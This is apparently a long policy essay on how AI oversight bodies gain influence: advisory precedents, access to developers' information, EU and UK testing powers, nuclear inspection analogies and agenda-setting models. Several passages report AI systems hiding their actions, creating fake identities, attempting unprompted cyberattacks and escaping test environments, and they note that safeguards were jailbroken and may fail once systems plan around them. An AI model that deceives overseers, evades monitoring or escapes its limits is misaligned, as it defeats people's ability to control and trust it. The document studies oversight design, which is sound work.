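In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for experiments with recombinant DNA, in which scientists join genetic material from different organisms. Some residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some Harvard biologists feared that a modified microbe might escape. The city council called for a moratorium on the riskier experiments, and the universities observed it. The city also appointed a review board of residents, which included a nurse, a doctor, an engineer and a nun who worked in hospital administration, but no specialist in recombinant DNA.

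After about four months of hearings, the board recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead under federal guidelines. It also recommended extra safeguards, including a city committee to oversee the work and health monitoring for laboratory staff. The council wrote the recommendations into a local ordinance the next month.

This is the best precedent for lay advice on a technical subject. The members learned enough to propose specific additions to rules that federal experts wrote. But they had months to do it, and they were judging a category of experiments rather than diagnosing a particular accident. The case therefore fits fairly well with Xiyue's view that assemblies should set limits in advance and leave incidents to specialists.

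The moratorium explains much of the board's influence. The disputed experiments were on hold while members deliberated, so Harvard had a reason to answer their questions quickly and well. Meta, by contrast, can assess a recommendation for a year while its existing rule stays in force. The Cambridge board also told the scientists that they could proceed, so we don't know whether the council would have adopted a permanent ban as readily, or whether the universities would have accepted one without contesting it.

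### Advisers whom companies could ignore

Axon has responded very differently to advice from its ethics board. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on police body cameras, and Axon agreed not to. Axon already sold cameras without the feature, so following the advice meant giving up a possible future product rather than an existing one. In 2022 a majority of the board voted against a limited trial of Taser-equipped drones with police. Weeks later, after a school shooting in Texas, Axon announced a plan to use such drones in schools, and most of the board's members resigned over it.

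Axon paused the project within days of announcing it. Schuett and colleagues list resignation and publicity as ways to put pressure on a company that has no legal duty to follow advice, and both seem to have worked here, at least for a time. But resignation is a poor power to depend on, because the members could use it only once and Axon had fewer internal critics afterwards.

Google disbanded its advisory council in 2019 before the eight members had met, after thousands of employees signed a petition against one of them. The employees had no formal power over the council, but Google needed them to keep working. Their success suggests that a company listens to people whose cooperation it needs, and an outside adviser may have nothing comparable to withhold.

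The UN scientific panel, which is further from the companies, published a brief on the attack on Hugging Face on 21 September 2026. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the panel concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems. It also warned that safeguards may fail once AI systems can understand and plan around them.

Such a brief may influence many people, but its influence is very hard to measure because the panel sets out options and no developer has to say which it will adopt. It is also too early to expect results from a brief from September 2026. The climate panel that inspired proposals for such a body took years to influence national laws, and nobody can say precisely how much of any law is due to it.

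### How advisers can raise their own scores

Another problem with adoption rates is that advisers choose what to recommend. A board that expects a refusal may ask for less, or not ask at all. It may be timid, or it may sensibly be saving its influence for requests that could succeed. In Crawford and Sobel's model, it has another reason to hold back, because a company learns little from an adviser it expects to object to everything.

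Suppose a board identifies 60 cheap improvements and 40 expensive ones, and the developer accepts 90% of the cheap ones and 10% of the expensive ones.

| What the board recommends | Cheap changes adopted | Expensive changes adopted | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 improvements | 54 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 58% |
| All the cheap ones and 10 of the expensive ones | 54 of 60 | 1 of 10 | 79% |

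The second board's adoption rate is 21 percentage points higher than the first's, but the developer makes three fewer changes, and the three it leaves out are all expensive. If those changes would have prevented a disaster, the second board was less effective despite its higher adoption rate.

How a board words its advice also affects its adoption rate. The Oversight Board learned to ask for one specific change at a time and to state what would count as success, because Meta had misread or reframed some of its early requests. This reform was sensible, but if a board splits a request into five parts and the company accepts the four easy ones, the board can report 80% adoption instead of one partial success. We therefore can't compare the Oversight Board's 34% with the NTSB's 80% and learn much about which of them has more influence.

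None of the bodies discussed here has published a record of the recommendations it considered and dropped. Without such records, outsiders can't measure how much these bodies censor themselves, and should treat every adoption rate as a measure of agreement between adviser and recipient. Some of that agreement arises because the adviser persuades the recipient, and some because the adviser avoids recommendations it expects the recipient to reject.

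### When advice has worked

Advice has worked best where its recipient could turn it into a rule. The Cambridge council passed an ordinance, the FAA regulated airlines, and the Irish government put questions to a binding referendum. The advisers in each case had no hard power but reported to someone who did. This supports part of the case for information and public answers, whose advocates never claimed that advisers could work without legislators or regulators. It also supports the case for hard powers, whose advocates would add that somebody has to hold those powers for AI.

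Recommendations were also more likely to be followed when delay was inconvenient for the party that had to respond. Harvard's experiments waited for the review board, while Meta's rules continue unchanged during a feasibility assessment. Even if an AI oversight body were only advisory, a law could require a developer to wait 30 days after receiving its advice and to publish the reasons for its decision before launching. The developer could still reject the advice, but it could no longer make the advice irrelevant by launching first.

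Deadlines and public tests of success seem to help a little. Shiffman and colleagues report that Meta's replies became more complete as the Oversight Board began to grade them and clarify what it wanted. Meta's initial replies still often lacked a timetable. A company can also meet a deadline with an answer that has no substance. A better duty would limit how long a company may keep a recommendation under assessment and then require it to accept or refuse.

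How much a recommendation costs to follow seems to matter more than any of these procedures. Meta rewrites rules more readily than it rebuilds enforcement, and railways took half a century to install automatic train control. The main exception is Axon, which paused a new drone product after its advisers objected, but only once they had resigned in public. These records contain no case of a company giving up an important product for long because advisers with no other source of power asked it to. Advice alone will therefore probably improve testing and disclosure at AI companies but rarely stop a launch.

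### What developers would have to record

The records above come from social media, transport, climate policy and biology, and nobody has yet kept a comparable one for advice to AI developers. A useful register would need at least these entries for each recommendation:

- its exact wording, and the date on which the developer received it
- what the developer planned to do beforehand, in a sealed statement that an auditor opens later
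- the developer's estimate of the cost, in money and in days of delay
- the reply, with reasons
- what an independent checker found six and twelve months later
- any recommendation that the advisers drafted and dropped, with their reasons

The sealed plan would be the most valuable entry, because it would separate the changes caused by advice from those the developer already planned to make. The cost estimates would show whether, and how steeply, adoption falls as advice becomes more expensive to follow. Developers might exaggerate the costs of advice they disliked, so the auditor would need to compare the estimates with what the changes eventually cost.

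A fair test of hard powers would also need to compare launches with and without them. A regulator could randomly assign each launch to a body that can only advise or to one that can also delay it. If advisers changed 10% of launches in the first group and 30% in the second, the study would need about 62 launches in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A single developer doesn't launch that many major models in several years. Researchers could pool developers or study smaller decisions, such as safeguards and test plans, though those results might not carry over to the launches that people worry about most.

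## Whether access to information works without power to compel it

An adviser needs to know a lot about a model to give useful advice, and the developer holds most of that knowledge. The second dispute between the three positions is over how outsiders should get it. Some developers already give evaluators access by agreement. Supporters of this approach think evaluators learn more from engineers who want to help than from lawyers answering a demand. Others reply that a company can withdraw access just when the results would hurt it, so an oversight body needs a right of access with a penalty for refusal.

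### What an evaluator has to see

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed list of the information an independent verification organisation (IVO) needs. An IVO is a licensed group of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria for safety and reliability. The list covers "upstream" information about how the developer built the model and "downstream" information about what happens when people use it. The last column of the table suggests what an evaluator could do with each kind.

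| What the evaluator needs | Who usually holds it | What it helps to check |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, design methods and records of each version | The developer | Whether the tested model is the one on sale |
| Test protocols and results from before release | The developer | Whether the developer reported every test or only the good ones |
| Details of the safeguards | The developer | Whether a dangerous ability is absent or merely blocked |
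| Interviews with staff | The developer and the organisations that use the model | Whether people did what the documents describe |
| Operating logs, complaints and incident records | Mostly the organisations that use the model | Whether faults appear in real use |

A developer could hand over every document about one version of a system and then sell a slightly different one. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore tie each finding to a specific version and setting, and ask for a new assessment when either changes. They also point out that much downstream information doesn't exist because nobody collects it, and a right of access can't produce it.

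Even when the information exists, the right of access may not cover the party that holds it. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency relied on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, for data about the algorithm it used. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency did not provide complete, credible data on time, and later audits suffered. A hospital that uses a frontier model would be in much the same position, so an evaluator of the hospital's system would also need access to the developer.

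The most useful part of Kalkar and colleagues' paper covers what happens when a company refuses access. The evaluator records beforehand which question it is asking and what evidence it needs, and a separate oversight body checks that the request is proportionate. A company that objects must propose an alternative. If the two sides can't agree, an arbitrator makes a final, binding decision. Kalkar and colleagues model this partly on the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets large online platforms propose other data when researchers ask for access.

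If the developer still doesn't provide the evidence, the evaluator can issue a finding of "insufficient evidence" and explain what it could not assess. This might work without a fine if hospitals or insurers refused to deal with a developer that received such a finding. It would do little if customers bought the model anyway. The arbitrator would also still need a law or contract to make its decisions binding.

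### California's voluntary verifiers

California's governor signed SB 813, a law on independent verification organisations (IVOs), on 9 September 2026. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, calls it the first law of its kind in the nation, although Connecticut had passed a pilot programme for IVOs in May.

The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set the requirements for becoming an IVO. Kalkar and colleagues describe this as the deadline for designating IVOs, but it is the deadline for setting the requirements. The agency must consider an applicant's expertise, its methods and its independence from the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay an IVO at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

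SB 813 gives IVOs no right of access to a developer's documents, systems or staff, and it states that no developer has to hire one. An IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but it doesn't have to publish its findings about any model. If an IVO asks for a file that a developer wants to keep private, the developer can hire another IVO or use none.

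The law gives developers a small reason to take part. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though it doesn't decide the case. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that under an earlier version, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. This much larger reward might have persuaded more developers to open their files to verifiers, but it would also have given them a strong reason to choose a lenient one.

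Illinois has chosen compulsion through SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028. Comparing Illinois with California will not be very informative, because the same companies operate in both states and can show customers in California an audit done for Illinois.

### Testing by invitation in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute is the best evidence for voluntary access. It receives models before deployment under voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to the Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

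This has produced findings that were probably unwelcome to the developers. When Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release, the institute was the only non-American organisation with access to assess its safety, according to CEPA. Within a week, it published a warning that Mythos could hack into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure. Eastern Eye reports that in other recent tests, AI systems attempted cyberattacks, created fake identities and hid their actions without being instructed to.

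In its first public review of the field, in December 2025, the institute reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method for defeating a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. The institute's reports to developers may have helped, but developers also test their own safeguards, so the figures don't show whether the reports made a difference.

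These results are evidence that companies don't only invite evaluators who will flatter them. They are weaker evidence of how a company behaves when a particular result could prevent a launch. The institute's access also became much less reliable in September 2026.

| Model | The institute's access before release |
|---|---|
| The first Mythos and Fable models | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, launched on 1 September | No |
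| GPT-6 Astra, launched in September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, launched on 22 September | Reportedly no, at the White House's request |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Testing under way by 12 October |

The first row relies on a minister's statement to the House of Lords, reported in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For the September models, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a letter in which the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1. It also cites Politico, whose sources said the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their later models from the institute until American authorities had tested them.

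The White House then reversed its policy, and American developers can again share models with the institute before release, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the change on 12 October. When a reporter asked whether it would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

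If Politico's account is right, a British law with heavy fines might not have helped much. OpenAI and Anthropic would have faced conflicting demands from two governments, and would probably have obeyed the American one, which had already used export controls against Anthropic in June. Britain could ban the sale of untested models at home, but a developer might prefer a few weeks without British sales to a dispute with Washington.

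The Mythos 5.1 case is more troubling for voluntary access, because Anthropic gave the model to similar American bodies but not to the institute that had publicly criticised the model's predecessor. No evidence shows that the criticism was the reason, but an evaluator that depends on invitations can't rule it out and may word its next report a little more gently.

### Demanding answers in Brussels

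Until August 2026, the European Commission also relied on developers' voluntary cooperation for access to their models. OpenAI offered it access to a new cybersecurity model. Anthropic held four or five meetings with Commission officials about Mythos without reaching an agreement on access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The British institute was already testing Mythos, although it had no more legal power than the Commission had then.

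On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which its AI Office oversees. Three articles matter most here:

- Under Article 91, the Commission can request a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. EUR-Lex notes that this can include access to the source code.
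- Under Article 101, it can fine a developer that refuses these requests or gives false answers, as well as one that breaks the rules on models.

The largest possible fine is 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission sent its first binding requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Borak (2026) had reported them three days earlier in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The Commission asked leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after launch. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

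Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had answered the first questions about safety. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she says the AI Office had just sent them further questions about the escapes from their test environments. The office asked how many incidents had happened, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the companies' answers arrived on 24 November.

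The Commission has not yet fined anyone. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Compulsion has so far produced answers, which the Commission's requests for access to Mythos did not. It isn't yet clear whether those answers contain anything the companies would otherwise have withheld. Virkkunen also admitted that Brussels had learned of some incidents from the press, even though developers are legally required to report them, and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A fine may persuade a developer to search its logs more carefully, but the developer can't disclose an incident it hasn't noticed.

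The law may also leave out some of the most important information. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because the agents escaped during tests and the Act contains exemptions for research. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around this by treating the escapes as a failure to assess risks properly. If the Commission loses that argument, it could have strong rights over models on the market but weak ones over the unreleased models that most worry many experts.

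### When a fine is large enough

Suppose a developer has annual sales of $40 billion and therefore faces a maximum fine of $1.2 billion. It holds a test record that, if regulators saw it, would delay a launch and cost the developer $300 million. If it expects a 50% chance of the full fine for hiding the record, the expected fine is $600 million, so it does better to hand the record over.

At a 20% chance of being fined, the expected fine falls to $240 million and the developer gains by hiding the record. If hiding a record were worth $1 billion, the developer would hide it at either probability. These figures are invented, and they leave out reputational damage and the risk that regulators restrict the developer's model. But they suggest that a fine will work better for routine files than for the few that could stop a major launch.

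An open refusal is easy to notice, so the chance of a penalty should be high, but an omission is much harder to spot. This is a good reason to combine document requests under Article 91 with tests under Article 92, since an engineer who tests the model may find an ability that is missing from the documents. Regular tests would raise the chance of catching an omission even if the maximum fine stayed the same.

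The AI Office seems to prefer informal talks when developers agree to them. The European Commission describes technical talks with developers as "a first tool of choice", even after its enforcement powers began. The talks are formally voluntary, but a developer that refuses them can now expect a formal request. In August, companies that lacked training-data summaries and had stayed away from informal talks received such requests.

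### Evaluators inside the companies

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September could learn things that neither the British institute nor the AI Office would know to request. For example, someone with an employee's access can read an engineer's recent complaint. The Commission's lawyers can ask for "all relevant records", but they would have to know that such a complaint might exist, and the company would first decide which records are relevant.

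Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the access that Anthropic promised as permanent, but unless a contract or law gives the evaluators a right to stay, the company can remove them. Their position is similar to that of the auditors under the White House Accord, whom each company chooses and pays.

Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has since partnered with Accenture, a large consulting firm, to set up an evaluation practice. They don't name any other evaluator that either company has admitted under the pledge. They also report early tensions over what evaluators may publish, and questions about whether evaluators will get enough time and information to reach sound conclusions.

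Evaluators could lose their independence even if nobody threatened to remove them. Many of them share with developers' staff the same friends, former employers and ideas about which risks matter. Kalkar and colleagues worry that this will produce an intellectual "monoculture", in which evaluators look hard for the dangers that developers already study and miss everyday failures in hospitals or benefit offices.

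The invitation is still worth accepting, because an embedded evaluator who learns which records exist could tell a regulator what to demand, if the contract permitted it. A developer would be less open with an evaluator who could report to a regulator, so the contract could limit reporting to a short list of serious matters, such as an escaped agent or a concealed test result.

### Police boards with different powers

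AI oversight is too new for a statistical comparison between invited and compulsory access, but civilian boards have overseen the police in American cities for decades. Some only read the department's finished investigation of a complaint. Others investigate for themselves and can issue subpoenas, which are enforceable orders to hand over documents or testify.

Mir Usman Ali and his co-authors have studied whether a city's police performance is related to having a board and to the scope of that board's authority. They tend to find better results on some outcomes where boards have broad authority. This is encouraging for supporters of formal powers, but it is fairly weak evidence about access to information. Boards with broad authority often have several rights together, such as investigating complaints and recommending discipline, so the comparison can't show which right made the difference.

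Cities also don't adopt powerful boards at random. A city may create one after a notorious killing, while also replacing the police chief and rewriting the rules on force. Policing might have improved even without the board, especially if the previous year was unusually bad. The choice of outcome also matters, since complaints could rise because officers behave worse or because residents have started to trust the board.

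New York's Civilian Complaint Review Board has more direct evidence of how seeing a record helps investigators. In a 2020 review, it reported that investigators could establish what had happened in about three-quarters of fully investigated complaints with body-camera video, compared with about two-fifths of those without. The two groups of incidents may have differed in other ways, but the video probably accounts for at least part of such a large gap.

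The board had subpoena power, but it still had to request the recordings from the police department and faced long delays. A legal right to information can therefore leave an investigator waiting if the other side controls the archive. For an AI evaluator, direct access to a developer's log system might be more useful than a right to demand copies.

### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Nuclear inspection has a longer history of compulsory access. Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency mainly checked nuclear material that governments had declared. Iraq had accepted these inspections, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha. After the Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that they had not inspected.

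The inspectors had a binding right of access to declared material and had used it. They also had a right to request special inspections elsewhere, but the agency had not used that right to search for secret sites. Under its procedures, inspectors could confirm that Iraq's declared uranium was in the right place, but they learned very little about what Iraq had not declared.

The discoveries of 1991 depended on much stronger powers. Iraq had just lost a war, and the UN Security Council required it to open any site to inspectors while economic sanctions remained in force. Even so, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots in June when inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying enrichment equipment. In September, Iraqi officials held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days after it found documents about the weapons programme.

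In 1997, the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors wider rights in the countries that accept it.

| | Standard agreement | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the government declares | Nuclear material and the facilities that hold it | Also uranium mines, related research, the manufacture of key equipment and every building on a nuclear site |
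| Where inspectors normally go | Agreed points in declared facilities | Also other buildings on nuclear sites, and further locations to resolve questions |
| Usual notice | From a day to a week | A day, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting |

A comparable right for AI would cover the model a developer submits for testing, as well as its unannounced models, large training runs and internal agents. The comparison is limited because enrichment leaves traces of uranium that inspectors can find by wiping a wall with a cloth, while a developer can delete a model and leave much less behind. AI inspectors would have to rely more on chip records, electricity use and interviews with staff.

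The protocol also shows how voluntary access can end. Iran applied it voluntarily from 2003 to 2006, stopping after the agency's board reported the country to the Security Council. Iran resumed in 2016 under an international agreement and stopped again in 2021, and the agency then lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. Both times, inspectors lost access when relations were at their worst and other governments most wanted to know what Iran was doing.

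The International Atomic Energy Agency had a binding right to inspect sites in North Korea, but that right did not secure access. In 1993, after samples suggested that the country had made more plutonium than it admitted, the agency demanded a special inspection of two sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The right was still of some use, because refusing a formal demand gave the UN Security Council clearer evidence that North Korea had broken a rule than refusing a voluntary request would have.

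Willing cooperation can give inspectors more access than the law requires. South Africa disclosed in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons, and then gave inspectors unusually wide access to records and former staff. This let them check the programme's history, which they never managed to do in North Korea. But South Africa had already decided to give up its weapons, so it had good reasons to be open. An AI developer may likewise cooperate fully if it has decided to delay a launch, but not if it is determined to go ahead.

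### Seeing, understanding and publishing

A penalty helps an oversight body obtain records, but it doesn't give the body engineers who can understand them, and it may not let the body disclose what they contain. The British institute had no right to see Mythos, but it had staff who could test the model and publish a warning within a week. Even if the Commission had been able to demand the model at the time, it might have learned less about it and taken longer.

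Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the unit that oversees the riskiest general-purpose models as small and qualified independent evaluators as even scarcer. An office that can't interpret an answer will end up relying on the developer's interpretation, which is Aghion and Tirole's problem again. A large request can make this worse, because ten thousand pages of test logs would keep a team of five busy for months, and the developer could truthfully claim to have provided everything.

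The government also doesn't always disclose what the institute has tested. When a member of parliament asked in January 2026 whether the institute had tested the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, the minister replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on such matters (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In a debate recorded by Westminster Brief, Anneliese Dodds MP complained that the institute's testing had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. Without a public record, outsiders can't tell whether the institute missed the fault, warned xAI about it or never tested for it.

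Some findings need to stay private, because a description of how to defeat a safeguard would help criminals. Kalkar and colleagues suggest different reports for different readers. The company and the body that oversees evaluators would receive all the findings, as would a regulator or court if the company needed to correct something. Organisations that use the model would learn how it performs in their setting. The public would get a short statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits.

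This is a sensible way to protect secrets, but it only works if the company can't choose the wording of the public statement. The right to publish it is probably the most important term for an invited evaluator to obtain. A developer can more easily cut off an evaluator who has to leave quietly than one who is allowed to announce that the access has ended and list the unfinished tests.

### How to find out whether compulsion adds anything

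The replies that OpenAI and Anthropic sent to Brussels in November offer an unusually good test of whether compulsion yields more information, because both companies had already disclosed incidents voluntarily. The AI Office could count the incidents, affected organisations and faulty safeguards that appeared only in the answers to its binding requests, and publish the totals without revealing technical secrets. Large totals would make the case for compulsory access much stronger.

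A total of zero would be harder to interpret, because the companies might have disclosed everything the first time or left out the same things twice. The office could find out which by using Article 92 to examine a sample of logs and models itself. It would also need to separate deliberate omissions from incidents the developers had not noticed, because the right remedy for unnoticed incidents would be better monitoring.

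For invited access, the British institute could keep a register of what it asked for, what it received and how long it waited. The overall rate of cooperation would not show whether developers were refusing the most important requests. Suppose the institute made 200 requests in a year and developers refused 10, a cooperation rate of 95%. If 40 of the requests concerned the most dangerous models and 8 of the refusals were among them, developers refused 20% of the requests that mattered most and about 1% of the others.

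The register should also record who caused each refusal. A penalty could help if developers refused because they feared the results. But if the US government had told them to refuse, a larger fine would mostly punish them for obeying it, and Britain would need an agreement with the United States instead.

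## What agenda and proposal rights add to a vote

An oversight body that has seen all of a developer's records may still only be able to vote yes or no on what the developer proposes. The third dispute is about how much power that vote gives the body. Most demands for hard powers include a veto. In the best-known model of such votes, a veto alone often achieves little, because the outcome depends mainly on who writes the proposal and what happens if it fails.

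### An offer that voters can only accept or refuse

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models local referendums on public spending, such as votes on American school budgets. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget. Voters can accept or reject it but can't propose a different one. If they reject it, spending reverts to a default level set by law, which the official can't change.

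The official in the model wants the largest budget he can get, so he proposes the largest one that at least half the voters prefer to the default. The worse the default is, the larger the budget voters will accept. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. If the bridge is sound, voters will approve only a modest replacement, or none. If it is in poor condition, they will approve a much more expensive one, even though the old bridge's condition should not affect the best size for the new one.

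A rule meant to protect voters can therefore hurt them. If every tax needs their approval, rejecting the official's proposal leaves the schools with no money, and the official can use that threat to pass a large budget. Romer and Rosenthal show that a large majority of voters may be better off if the official can raise some tax without their approval.

They also proposed a test using school districts in Oregon, which needed voters' approval to spend more than a legal base. The base depended on a district's spending in 1916 and grew by 6% a year. The model predicts that, other things equal, districts with a low base will spend more than those with a high one. When Romer and Rosenthal later studied Oregon's referendums, the results broadly fitted this prediction. Spending was higher where a lost vote would have left too little money to keep the schools open.

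### Two weeks of testing or twelve

The same reasoning applies when a developer and an oversight body must settle how many weeks outside testers get with a model before its release. The developer wants 2 weeks, the body wants 12, and each prefers outcomes closer to its own number. One side proposes a number, and the other either accepts it or refuses, which leaves the default in place. A side that finds the proposal and the default equally good accepts.

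Suppose first that the default is 0 weeks, because no rule requires outside testing.

- If the developer proposes, the body compares the offer with 0, which is 12 weeks from what it wants. It will accept anything from 0 to 24, so the developer proposes 2 and gets it.
- If the body proposes, the developer compares the offer with 0, which is 2 weeks from what it wants. It will accept anything from 0 to 4, so the body asks for 4.

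Now suppose an existing rule already requires 10 weeks.

- If the developer proposes, the body will accept only 10 to 14, and the best the developer can get is 10.
- If the body proposes, the developer will accept anything up to 10, so the body asks for 10.

Finally, suppose a developer without an agreement has to wait 26 weeks.

- If the developer proposes, the body compares the offer with 26, which is 14 weeks from what it wants. It will accept anything up to 26, so the developer again proposes 2 and gets it.
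- If the body proposes, the developer is so far from what it wants that it too will accept anything up to 26. The body asks for 12 and gets it.

The table adds two more defaults, which follow from the same steps.

| Default, in weeks | Result if the developer proposes | Result if the body proposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 20 | 4 | 12 |
| 26 | 2 | 12 |

With no oversight body and no rule, the developer would test for 2 weeks. A body that can only vote gains nothing from its veto when the default is 0 weeks, but when the default is 10, the veto preserves 8 weeks of testing that the developer would otherwise cut. A veto protects existing rules, but to get new constraints, a body needs the right to make proposals and a default the developer dislikes. With a default of 0, a body that can make proposals gets 4 weeks only because the developer wants some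 testing. If the developer wanted none, the body could not get any by making proposals.

The 26-week wait in the bottom row is a weaker threat against the developer than it seems, because the body also thinks 26 weeks is far too long, and the developer knows it. A rule that no model launches without an oversight body's consent can have the same weakness. If the members would rather see a model launch after brief testing than not launch at all, the developer can offer them just brief testing.

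American budgets show a similar pattern. *Presidential Influence on Congressional Appropriations Decisions* (Kiewiet and McCubbins 1988) found that presidents could use the veto to hold spending down when they wanted less than Congress did, but not to raise it when they wanted more. A president who wants a larger budget for an agency gains little by vetoing the bill that funds it.

### Hidden preferences and repeated offers

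The example covers one issue and one round of bargaining, and both sides know what the other wants. Each assumption makes a difference.

Suppose the default is 26 weeks, the developer wants 2, and it thinks the body is equally likely to want 12 or 18. A body that wanted 18 would refuse an offer of 2, because 26 is closer, but would accept 10. If the developer offers 2, it ends up with either 2 or 26, which is on average 12 weeks from what it wants. An offer of 10 is certain to pass and is only 8 weeks away, so the developer offers 10. A body that wants 12 therefore gets 8 more weeks than it would if the developer knew its preference. This gives members a reason to keep their minimum demand private, which is awkward for a body that is supposed to deliberate in public.

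Repeated bargaining can also help the side that only votes. A body that expects to review the same developer's next ten models may refuse a poor offer on the first to get better offers later, even if refusing leaves it worse off in the short run. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal 1979) extends Romer and Rosenthal's model to a series of elections, but there the official who makes the proposals exploits the sequence. The two sides can also trade across issues. For example, the body might settle for 4 weeks of testing if the developer also lets it read the system's logs.

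The example also assumes that nobody can amend a proposal. If the body proposes 12 weeks and the developer can change the number to 2 before the final vote, the developer has the proposal right in practice. A charter that gives a body the right to propose conditions should also specify who can amend them and how.

### Choosing the order of votes

Agenda rights matter inside an oversight body too. Suppose nine members are deciding whether to launch a model, launch it with restrictions, or delay it. The members form three groups of three.

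| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Launch | Restrict | Delay |
| B | Restrict | Delay | Launch |
| C | Delay | Launch | Restrict |

In a series of two-way votes, launch beats restrict by six votes to three, restrict beats delay, and delay beats launch. A chair who wants a delay can hold the vote between launch and restrict first, so that launch wins and then loses to delay. To get a launch instead, the chair can start with restrict against delay, because restrict wins that vote and then loses to launch.

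Members who foresee this result can vote differently. In the first sequence, group A could vote for restrict in the opening round. Restrict would then beat delay, and group A would get its second choice instead of its last. The chair could respond by starting with restrict against delay. Groups B and C would then back delay, knowing that restrict would lose to launch in the final vote.

According to *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, an article in the American Political Science Review, the person who sets the agenda has almost dictatorial influence if everyone votes sincerely. Much of the earlier literature found that strategic voting reduces this influence considerably, but it considered only one type of agenda. The article allows for all the types that parliaments commonly use and finds that the agenda then has more influence, even with strategic voters. A developer that can't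 choose an oversight body's members might therefore still gain a lot from choosing its chair or drafting its rules of procedure.

### A right to be consulted becomes a right to delay

The European Parliament has had several sets of legislative rights since the 1970s, which makes it a better case than most for testing what agenda and proposal rights add to a vote. EU law usually starts with a proposal from the Commission. The Council, made up of national ministers, then decides on it, alone or with the Parliament.

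In the 1970s the Parliament generally had only a right to give an opinion. In March 1979 the Council asked for its opinion on production quotas for isoglucose, a sweetener made from starch. The Parliament debated the proposal in May, at its last session before the first direct elections, but sent it back to committee without giving an opinion. The Council adopted the quotas in June without waiting for one. Two producers, Roquette Frères and Maizena, challenged them in court, and the Parliament joined the case on their side. In October 1980 the European Court of Justice annulled the quota regulation, holding that the Council had to receive the Parliament's opinion, not just ask for it.

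The European Parliament could now hold up a law by withholding its opinion. It changed its rules of procedure so that members could vote on amendments, ask the Commission to accept them, and postpone the final vote if the Commission refused. In *The Power to Delay*, Kardasheva (2009) found that the Parliament won concessions this way.

But the Parliament could only delay a law this way, not block it. The Council consulted the Parliament on the isoglucose quotas, adopted them again in 1981 with effect from the original date, and won when producers challenged the new regulation. In 1995 the Court also limited the Parliament's use of delay. The Parliament had agreed to treat a regulation on tariffs as urgent, then ended its session without voting on it. The Court ruled that the Parliament had failed to cooperate in good faith and that the Council could go ahead without its opinion.

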